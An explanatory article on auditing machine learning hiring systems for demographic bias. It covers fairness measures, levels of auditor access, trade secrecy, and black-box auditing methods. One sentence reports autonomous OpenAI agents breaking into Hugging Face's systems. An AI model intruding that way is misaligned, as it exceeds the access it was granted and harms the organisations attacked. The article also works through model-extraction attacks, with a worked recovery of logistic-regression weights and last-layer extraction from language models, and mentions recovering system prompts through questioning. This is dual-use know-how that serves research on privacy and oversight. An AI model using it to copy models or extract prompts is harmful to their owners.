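# Detecting bias in machine learning systems while keeping their internals private

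## What is a bias audit, and how much of a system can an auditor see?

A bias audit tests whether a machine learning system treats some groups of people worse than others. Companies and public bodies use these systems to screen job applicants, set credit limits, approve mortgages and estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The statistics behind the audits are older than the software. Researchers argued over competing definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They resumed the debate after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it had found racial bias in COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. New York City now requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

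Suppose an employer buys a résumé-scoring model from a software firm, and an auditor wants to know whether the model puts women at a disadvantage. The auditor asks to inspect the model, the résumés it was trained on and the scores it has given so far. The firm refuses because the model is its main asset and the résumés describe people who never agreed to let a stranger read them. But Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that AI screeners can reject qualified applicants for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the same unresolved dispute across the AI industry, in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy.

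### The model and what surrounds it

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Developers supply examples, such as old résumés with a record of who got the job, and a training program adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the examples reasonably well. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. To score a new résumé, the function takes it as a list of numbers and computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then the score. If the old decisions favoured men, weights that reproduce those decisions will tend to favour men too, even if nobody wrote a rule that prefers them.

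Someone has to choose a cutoff to turn a model's scores into decisions, and that cutoff is not part of the model. If it is low enough for everyone to pass, outcomes don't differ between groups, whatever the model's weights. With a higher cutoff, the same weights may produce a large difference.

A system built on a language model, which reads and writes text, includes more than the model's weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists system prompts (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's message), stores of documents from which the system retrieves facts, logs of past use, and traces of the other software it has called. An employer who adds "look for a good cultural fit" to the system prompt may change who gets an interview without changing the weights, and an auditor who studied only the weights would miss this. The weights,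 all of these additions, the training data, the code and the development records count as the system's internals, which a user does not see.

### Demographic bias and cultural bias

A system shows demographic bias when it treats groups that differ in a protected attribute unequally, or makes errors at different rates for them. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. For example, Amazon once built software to review job applications, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women".

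Cultural bias is a systematic lean towards the values, language or knowledge of some cultures over others. Luo and colleagues found an example in ChatGPT's answer when asked what liberalism is. The answer stressed human rights and equality, as an English-speaking reader might expect, but left out the limits on government power that are prominent in Chinese accounts and the opposition to state intervention in the economy that Vietnamese accounts emphasise.

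In the Amazon case, decisions harmed people, so an auditor can count those decisions. The liberalism case involves no such decision or victim, and an auditor needs some account of what a balanced answer would contain before calling the answer lopsided. The measures below therefore apply only to demographic bias.

### Three ways to measure a difference

Write $A$ for an applicant's group, and let $\hat{Y} = 1$ when the system selects the applicant and $\hat{Y} = 0$ when it does not. The selection rate of group $a$ is the share of its applicants that the system selects:

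$$r_a = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a)$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

$$\text{gap} = |r_1 - r_0|$$

Goyal and colleagues define it slightly more generally, as the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. When the predictions are yes or no, the average is the selection rate, so the two formulas give the same result.

The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group:

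$$\text{impact ratio}_a = \frac{r_a}{\max_b r_b}$$

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and the system selects 300 (30%) from one group and 210 (21%) from the other. The gap is 9 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a common US benchmark, sets the minimum ratio at 0.80, so this system falls short. It would have needed to select 240 people from the less favoured group to meet the benchmark.

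The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same selection rates. Rates of 3% and 2.1% also give a ratio of 0.70, though the gap is less than one point. Rates of 90% and 81% give the same nine-point gap as before. Their ratio of 0.90 looks acceptable, but the second group's rejection rate, 19%, is almost double the first group's 10%. Readers ought to know when an auditor has chosen to report only one of the two figures.

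Neither figure takes account of who could do the job. Error rates do. Let $Y = 1$ for an applicant who is in fact qualified. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the system turns down, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects:

$$\text{FNR}_a = P(\hat{Y} = 0 \mid Y = 1, A = a) \qquad \text{FPR}_a = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 0, A = a)$$

The audit measure is the difference in an error rate between groups, for example the difference in false negative rates, $|\text{FNR}_1 - \text{FNR}_0|$. It can distinguish cases that have the same selection rates. In the example with 300 and 210 selections, assume for simplicity that everyone the system selects is qualified. If 400 people in the first group and 280 in the second are qualified, the system misses 25% of the qualified people in each group (100 of 400 and 70 of 280). If 400 people in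 each group are qualified, it misses 25% of them in the first group and 47.5% in the second. In both cases, the selection rates differ by nine points and their ratio is 0.70.

The measures can also conflict. In the version with 280 qualified people in the second group, if the employer insists on 300 selections from each group, the system must select at least 20 unqualified people from the second group and none from the first, so the false positive rates differ. In general, when the share of qualified people differs between groups, a system cannot have both equal selection rates and equal error rates unless its decisions carry no information about who is qualified. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality the audit will measure before any calculations are made.

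Much of the dispute over COMPAS concerned error rates. ProPublica reported that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants; its developer replied that the tool was fair and that ProPublica had made statistical mistakes. Error rates are also harder to obtain. An employer learns how well people do the job only by hiring them, so $Y$ is usually missing for people the system rejected.

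### What a ratio of 0.70 leaves open

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the standard error of the gap in selection rates (the typical sampling error) is about 1.9 percentage points, so a nine-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. With ten applicants in each group, selecting three from one group and two from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, and selecting one more from the second group would remove the difference.

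The overall ratio can also make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose half of each group applies for warehouse jobs and half for engineering jobs. The system selects 40% of the first group's warehouse applicants and 20% of its engineering applicants, compared with 45% and 8% for the second group. Overall, it selects 30% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, a ratio of 0.88, which passes. Among engineering applicants, the ratio is 0.40. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

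The size of a gap also doesn't identify its cause, and different causes call for very different remedies. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Justice Department and other US agencies, traces discrimination in automated systems to several sources, including unrepresentative or historically biased data and developers' mistaken assumptions about how a customer will use the product. A nine-point gap could result from any of these, or from an employer's recruitment drive that brought in many inexperienced applicants from one group.

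It also does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) set out the four-fifths rule in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures as a rule of thumb for enforcement. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". Smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can still defend it by validating it, for example with data showing that its scores predict job performance. Enforcement agencies also look first at the whole hiring process, and usually leave its parts alone if the total shows no adverse impact. A biased automated screen can therefore escape attention when a later interview stage offsets it.

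The EEOC is now abandoning the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. On 8 December, the commission voted 2-1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can still be liable, because the liability comes from the statute, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular procedure causes a disparate impact, the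 employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

### Four levels of access

To explain a gap rather than just detect it, an auditor usually has to see more than the system's decisions. The standard terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added the last of the four levels below.

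| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with the résumé model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Submit résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the results; compute selection rates on a test set |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate values, such as the probabilities behind an output | See that two rejected applicants scored 0.49 and 0.10, a difference that the decisions conceal |
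| White-box | The whole model, including weights and activations | Check whether the activations encode an applicant's sex when the résumé does not state it; trace which inputs move the score; retrain the model and test it again |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Find out whose past hiring decisions the model learned from, and what the developer's own bias tests found |

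Grey-box access varies in how much of the model an auditor can see. Goyal and colleagues' scale starts with the output alone, then adds the raw score behind it, then the activations of the model's last layer, and so on back to the first. One form of grey-box access, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, matters a great deal for keeping a model private because the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

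An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse. An auditor who has the training data but not the model can find out that most past hires were men, but cannot test the system on a single résumé. With the weights but no documents, an auditor can examine the model's internals and still not know who labelled the examples. For a biased hiring tool, the documents may well be more useful than the weights. They also contain no weights for a rival to copy, though they may contain a lot of private information.

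Other writers define these access levels differently, so comparing audits by label is risky. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, grey-box access means having the logs, system prompts and document stores but not the weights or training data, as a company does when it deploys somebody else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information about the system and white-box access with comprehensive information. This pairing suits a bias auditor poorly if the auditor could answer the question from the training data and the owner objects mainly to showing the weights.

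In practice, auditors who are independent of a developer tend to lack full access to its system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may see everything. Some developers, including those behind Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish some details of their systems, which lets outsiders examine more of them. A firm that sells résumé scores has little reason to publish such details.

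### Telling the public and telling an auditor

The software firm in the opening example could open its system in two ways, and people arguing about secrecy often confuse them. Public transparency means publishing the material for anyone to read, including competitors and attackers. Confidential disclosure means letting a few named people examine it under a duty of confidence and giving the public their conclusions.

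A firm that fears rivals will copy its model has a strong reason not to publish the weights, but a much weaker reason to turn away an auditor who works on the firm's own machines and has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) base their proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* on this difference. They write about safety and security at the leading AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to hiring tools. Publication is a poor way to provide oversight because many details are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their systems. Applicants' privacy is harder to protect because the firm cannot waive it on their behalf, and even under a non-disclosure agreement, the auditor is an additional stranger reading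 their résumés.

Confidential disclosure also has a drawback, which is that outsiders must take the auditor's word. How far they can trust it depends on terms that they seldom see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results. Goyal and colleagues give an example from a security incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

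The résumé firm could offer its auditor the same terms and advertise the result as an independent audit. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should disclose their access and methods. Without that information, a reader cannot know whether a clean result came from testing a few hundred résumés or from examining the weights and training data, which would provide much stronger evidence.

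## Why do developers keep the internals private?

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and data, citing competition and safety. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain that developers keep such details secret because models are expensive to train and easier to attack when attackers know more about them. The résumé firm also has to protect applicants' privacy, and it could argue that applicants would game a scoring rule they could read. It might also worry, without saying so, that a bad audit result would end up in court.

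### Trade secrecy

Developers rely on trade secret law largely because patents and copyright protect algorithms poorly. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal explains in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Supreme Court decisions in 2010 and 2014 all but ended patent protection for much US software. Copyright covers only the exact expression of the code, so a rival can implement the same method in different code. Under US law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has economic value for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

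The third condition matters most for an audit. The firm permanently loses the protection if it publishes its weights, but it can show them to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement without losing it, since such agreements are a standard precaution.

Some of what firms call secret would probably fail the first condition. According to Katyal, nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret until somebody discloses it, so companies assert that it does and usually succeed. In one New Jersey case, the supposedly proprietary software in a breath-alcohol tester turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms.

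### How a rival can copy a model by querying it

A firm can keep its weights on its own servers and still lose them. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to recover several common types of model from their answers alone. The easiest is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an applicant by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the résumé model uses only years of experience, $x_1$, and a test mark out of ten, $x_2$:

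$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)}}$$

Taking the log-odds of the probability undoes the curve and leaves a linear equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

The rival knows $x_1$, $x_2$ and $p$, and wants the three constants $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. Three made-up applicants are enough.

| Years | Test mark | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
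| 0 | 0 | 0.0474 | −3.00 | $b = -3$ |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.00 | $5w_1 + b = -1$ |
| 0 | 10 | 0.8808 | 2.00 | $10w_2 + b = 2$ |

So $b = -3$, $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, and the rival now has a copy of the model. For an applicant with four years' experience and a test mark of six, the copy gives log-odds of 1.6 and a probability of 0.832, the same as the original. A model with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough if they vary the features sufficiently. The rival could not work out $w_2$ from three applicants with the same test mark.

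Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on models they had trained themselves using commercial services. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes, and a decision tree for credit data on BigML's service with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

Returning only "select" or "reject" slows down copying but doesn't stop it. Suppose the cutoff is a probability of 0.5. For applicants with a test mark of zero, the decision flips at 7.5 years of experience, and a rival who keeps halving a range of 0 to 20 years can find that point to within about a week in ten queries. For applicants with no experience, the decision flips at a mark of six. The straight line through those two points separates everyone the model selects from everyone it rejects, so the rival can reproduce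 all the decisions, though not the probabilities. For more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without probabilities, but their copies still matched the targets on over 99% of possible inputs.

A firm gains little by refusing an auditor black-box access to a simple résumé-scoring model, because any client that can submit résumés could already have copied the model.

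### What queries have extracted from language models

Language models are far too large for anyone to solve for all their weights in this way, but Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, say 2,048 of them, into a much longer list of scores, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. Because every list of scores comes from only 2,048 numbers, once an attacker has collected slightly more than 2,048 lists from different prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can work out the model's width from the point where this happens, and can recover the last layer from the collected lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement that narrows this uncertainty to roughly a rotation.

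Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The last layer is a small part of a model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million (4,096 × 32,000) of the roughly seven billion weights.

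A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the company later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies.

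An audit takes far fewer queries than copying a model. When Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors estimating the fairness gap of small classifiers, they allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that copying a language model takes many queries, each of which may look innocent, so catching it requires watching the traffic over time. A developer can easily do that with a single known auditor.

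The defences may cause more trouble for auditors than auditors cause for developers. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect of distillation. An independent auditor who sends thousands of systematic prompts from a new account could easily look suspicious, and would then unknowingly measure the bias of altered answers.

### Why explanations speed up copying

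Rejected applicants want reasons, and a common form of explanation states how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly, which is the gradient of the score. For the applicant above with a probability of 0.832, the explanation would be that the probability rises at a rate of 0.056 per year of experience and 0.070 per test mark. In a logistic regression, each rate is the feature's weight multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which here is 0.140. Dividing the rates by 0.140 gives the weights, 0.4 and 0.5, and $b$ can then be calculated from the score. One answer with an explanation is therefore enough to recover the model, whereas it would take three answers without explanations, or 101 if the model had 100 features.

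The effect extends beyond logistic regression. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Milli and others in which an attacker with access to gradients could copy a small two-layer neural network almost bit for bit. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering, and the US agencies list extracting it among the advanced distillation tactics. A firm that refuses to explain its scores may therefore have a real commercial reason, though an explanation such as "your test mark was too low" would help a rival very little.

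### Personal data in the weights

Language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that extracted personal information from deployed models, and later ones that recovered gigabytes of verbatim training text from systems including ChatGPT. Memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of times the text appears during training. Other attacks determine whether a particular document was in the training data, or reconstruct training examples from a model's confidence scores.

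How far this applies to a hiring tool depends on the kind of model. The three constants in the logistic regression above can't contain anybody's résumé. But Tramèr and colleagues found that copying one variant, kernel logistic regression, recovered significant information about individual training examples, because it incorporates those examples directly. A language model fine-tuned on a firm's old résumés could conceivably repeat an applicant's phone number. Privacy is therefore a good reason to guard the training records, but only some models' weights. If a deployed model repeats applicants' details, its users can already extract them, and the applicants would be better off if an auditor noticed.

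### Attackers and applicants

Some models, such as spam filters, are built to detect hostile behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone with a copy of such a model can use it to learn how to avoid detection. If the weights were published, attackers could practise as often as they liked without being observed. The survey of agent security raises a similar concern about system prompts, which users can often recover through careful questioning and which can help them design an attack.

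A résumé model has fewer enemies of this kind, but applicants still have a reason to game it. Gaming means raising a score without having more of the quality the score is supposed to measure, and Katyal accepts that some decisions have to stay opaque to prevent it. The damage from gaming depends on the criterion. Applicants who learn that the test mark counts heavily may study, and perhaps become better at the job. But if they learn that the model gives extra credit for the word "captain", they can add it in white text at the bottom of the page, which makes the score less useful to the employer. Those who can pay for coaching will probably hear about it first, which could widen a gap between groups.

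The risk that applicants will game a hiring model is a weaker reason for keeping its criteria private than it looks, because a criterion that applicants can easily fake was probably a poor one. If the word "captain" on a résumé raises an applicant's score only because the firm's past hires played team sports, an auditor should know about it.

### Fear of evidence

A company may also avoid an audit because of what it might find. Companies have little reason to announce this motive, so it is hard to measure how common it is, but the incentive is clear. Katyal notes that many people never learn that an algorithm has discriminated against them, and that it can be hard to find plaintiffs or build a legal theory without compelling evidence. An audit could supply that evidence. If it showed that the résumé model selects women at 0.70 times the rate of men, a rejected woman would have an important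 part of a disparate impact claim. Applicants have already sued Workday, a large seller of hiring software.

Training data also carry a legal risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case about books.

An employer that doesn't calculate its selection rates lowers its chance of being sued, but it can still be liable because a disparate impact claim doesn't require the plaintiff to prove intent.

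### How much the large developers disclose

In an index of public disclosure, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and computing power were among the topics developers disclosed least about. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero in the category for basic model information, such as size, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, which helps to run the index.

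The fall since 2024 is partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Companies also became less cooperative, with the share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report falling from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their model weights, which ought to be the asset most worth protecting, yet they scored only 32 and 26. Publishing weights doesn't make up for withholding data that a bias auditor needs. IBM's high score also makes it hard to argue that companies need this much secrecy to stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much priority each company gives it. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and the other enterprise-focused companies were also more open than average, so its customers may be asking for information that a chatbot's users don't.

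### Civil rights and investment

Katyal objects that this secrecy has shielded discrimination from civil rights law. One of her examples is a charge that the American Civil Liberties Union filed against Facebook in 2018 over a tool that let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. A woman who never saw the advertisement had no rejection to complain about, and only Facebook and the advertiser could see the pattern.

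She also describes a dispute in which a company refused even confidential disclosure. North Carolina required makers of voting machines to deposit their source code with a state-approved agent. Diebold fought the requirement in court, then left the state rather than comply.

Katyal proposes that companies assess a system's effect on different groups before using it, and that the law protect employees who report bias. She doesn't ask companies to publish everything. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal statute, already gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

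Defenders of secrecy reply that it gives companies a reason to fund research. Senator Orrin Hatch, announcing an earlier version of that act, warned that trade secret theft threatens incentives to invest in research and development. Distillation makes this argument more pressing, because Anthropic says it lets a competitor acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues that legal protection may even encourage sharing, because firms that can rely on the law need fewer physical barriers. Others argue that secrecy slows innovation because companies duplicate each other's work.

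Protecting a firm's investment is a convincing reason to keep the internals from competitors, but an auditor who never builds a hiring tool takes no sales from the firm. Katyal's argument is also incomplete, because her examples show that secrecy can hide discrimination but not how much it has hidden.

### Publication or a single auditor

| Reason | If the firm publishes its internals | If it shows them to one auditor bound to confidence |
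|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | Legal protection ends | Protection continues |
| Copying | Any rival can use the weights | Small risk if the weights stay on the firm's machines |
| Gaming | Applicants can tailor their résumés | Almost no risk |
| Security | Attackers can practise on a copy | Some risk if the auditor keeps a copy that thieves could reach |
| Personal data | Anyone can read applicants' records | One more stranger can read them |
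| Evidence in court | Plaintiffs can run their own tests | A court may order the auditor to hand over its findings |

The risk that people will game the system is a reason not to publish the internals, but not a reason to withhold them from an auditor. The same is mostly true of trade secrecy and copying, except that an auditor who leaves the weights behind will still remember a clever training method, which matters if the next client is a rival of the developer. The security risk of giving an auditor access depends mostly on where the auditor does the work.

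Developers may hesitate to show their systems even to a single auditor, because doing so could expose personal data or produce evidence against them. Technical methods can reduce the privacy problem by letting the auditor compute selection rates without reading anyone's résumé, although the published results of an audit can still sometimes reveal an individual's protected attributes. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't remove the legal risk, since a court can generally override it. But the risk comes from having the firm's conduct examined, and a legislator deciding whether to require audits has no obvious reason to protect the firm from it.

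## How much demographic bias can be found from outputs alone?

A firm that keeps its model private usually can't stop an auditor from using it. Anyone with access to a client's account can submit résumés to a hiring model, for example, and record its decisions. Auditors with this black-box access rely on two main designs. In paired testing, the auditor changes a signal of group membership and keeps the rest of the input the same. In an outcome comparison, the auditor counts the decisions made about real people in each group.

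### Paired testing

To test the résumé model for sex bias, an auditor could take 1,000 résumés and make two copies of each, identical except that one applicant is called James and the other Emma. The auditor submits all 2,000 and compares the decisions within each pair. Suppose the model treats both copies alike in 940 pairs, selects only James in 45 and selects only Emma in 15. It then selects James three percentage points more often, since (45 − 15) / 1,000 = 0.03. If the model favored neither name overall, the 60 pairs with different decisions should divide roughly evenly, and chance would very rarely produce a split of 45 to 15.

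Pairing makes the estimate more precise because differences in education or experience cancel out within each pair. The 95% margin of error here is about 1.5 points, whereas it would be about 4 points for two separate sets of 1,000 résumés with selection rates near 30%.

Researchers used this design on human recruiters long before they used it on software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study, in which Patrick Kline and others sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The companies discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of the positions.

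A paired test measures only the effect of the signal the auditor changed. Suppose the model lowers scores for career breaks, which more women than men have. If the auditor changes only the name on an application from Emma to James, both copies contain the same career break, so the model treats them alike and the test finds no bias, even if the model rejects far more women in practice.

### Comparing real decisions

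An outcome comparison would pick up the effect of career breaks. The auditor collects decisions about real applicants, sorts them by group and subtracts one selection rate from the other. The difficulty is getting enough cases. With $n_1$ and $n_0$ applicants in the two groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0}}$$

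If both groups have $n$ applicants and selection rates near $r$, this rearranges to

$$n \approx 2r(1-r)\left(\frac{1.96}{\text{margin}}\right)^2$$

When selection rates are near 30%, measuring the difference between two groups' rates to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,800 cases per group, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 16,000. A large software vendor has that many applicants, but an employer filling one vacancy doesn't.

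An outcome comparison also can't separate the model's treatment of a group from differences between the applicants. If a smaller share of the women who applied had the required certificate, their selection rate would be lower regardless of how the model treated career breaks. The two designs measure different things, so an auditor who has the resources for both should run both.

### More queries or deeper access?

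An auditor negotiating with a firm might have to choose between more queries and a look at the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues devised a way to compare the two, along with a third resource, computing power. They simulated auditors by training neural networks to do the auditor's job, in seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor has to measure. In their fairness experiment, this was the demographic parity gap of a small classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions.
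2. Choose a way to score the auditor. They used the average absolute error, so an auditor who estimates a gap of 0.12 when the true gap is 0.09 has an error of 0.03.
3. Design an auditor model that turns a set of queries and answers into an estimate.
4. Choose the resources to vary. These were access (from the decision alone to all three hidden layers), the number of queries (4, 10, 50 or 100 per estimate) and the size of the auditor model (500 to 200,000 parameters).
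5. Train and test an auditor model at every combination.
6. Repeat with other auditor designs, and keep the best result for each combination.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that give the same error. If one curve passes through both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, deep access", an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

An auditor model needs many example classifiers to learn to estimate gaps, so Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650. Each classifier took five inputs, including a yes-or-no protected attribute, and was trained on its own synthetic dataset of 5,000 examples. An extra training term penalised the gap in some classifiers and rewarded it in others, to produce a wide range of gaps. The researchers trained the auditor models on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested them on 253 held-out ones. They measured each classifier's true gap by running it on 10,000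 fresh cases.

For auditor models with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger auditor model cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large auditor model, the decisions alone gave quite accurate estimates. But when the auditor's task was to catch a developer falsifying answers, access mattered most.

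A parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from outputs alone. The main limit is how many outputs the auditor has seen. The hidden layers might help the auditor guess the outputs for inputs that nobody has submitted, but submitting those inputs works better.

The figure for computing power probably depends partly on the experiment's design. With 100 queries, the auditor model received 5,450 numbers at once, and even one with a budget of 10,000 parameters had layers only two neurons wide. An auditor who subtracts two averages needs no trained model. But that auditor would do badly with 50 cases per group, because the margin of error would be about 18 points at selection rates near 30%. The simulated auditors were trained on over a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps, which a real auditor is unlikely to have.

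The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a commercial hiring system or a language model, because they come from tiny classifiers run on invented data. But the argument about averages doesn't depend on the size of the model. If an auditor only needs to know how large the gap is, the résumé firm has a reasonable case for offering unlimited queries instead of its weights.

### Choosing the next query

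The simulated auditors chose their queries at random. An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers sometimes needs far fewer. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 résumés that differ only in sex and years of experience, and knows that the model ignores sex and never prefers less experience to more. The auditor can sort the résumés by experience and find the cutoff by repeated halving. About 14 queries reveal all 10,000 decisions, from which the auditor can calculate the exact gap between the acceptance rates of the men and women in the pile.

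However, the auditor has now copied the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes learning about comparisons between groups instead. For example, a pair made up of one random applicant from each group could score +1 if the model selects only the first, −1 if it selects only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. With selection rates of 30% and 21%, 23.7% of pairs score +1 and 14.7% score −1, and the difference is the nine-point gap in selection rates. A score of 0 doesn't reveal whether the model selected both applicants or neither, so the comparisons reveal less than the decisions would.

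Ajarra and Basu's method builds on a technique that queries the model only where the remaining candidate explanations predict different outputs. It estimates the largest gap between any two groups and identifies the kinds of applicant for whom the gap is widest. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding a limited set of comparisons that would identify the underlying model is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. This doesn't guarantee that a particular model's internals stay private, because a problem that is hard in general can still be easy for a model with three constants.

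Using fewer queries also depends on knowing what sort of rule the model follows. A language model might score an applicant with nine years' experience below one with eight, and an auditor who had assumed that more experience never lowers a score would calculate a precise but wrong gap between groups. A random sample takes more queries, but its margin of error holds for any model.

### Facebook's job advertisements

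Outsiders have won discrimination cases without seeing a company's internals. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook and let the platform's algorithm decide who saw them. It reported that men were 96% of the people shown an advertisement for mechanics and 75% of those shown one for pilots. Women were 95% of those shown a nursery nurse job and 77% of those shown a psychologist job. Results in the Netherlands were similar, where Facebook showed receptionist jobs to women 97% of the time and mechanic jobs to men 96% of the time, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*.

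If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanic advertisement, the impact ratio for women was about 0.04. With a difference that large, a few dozen viewers would be enough to rule out chance.

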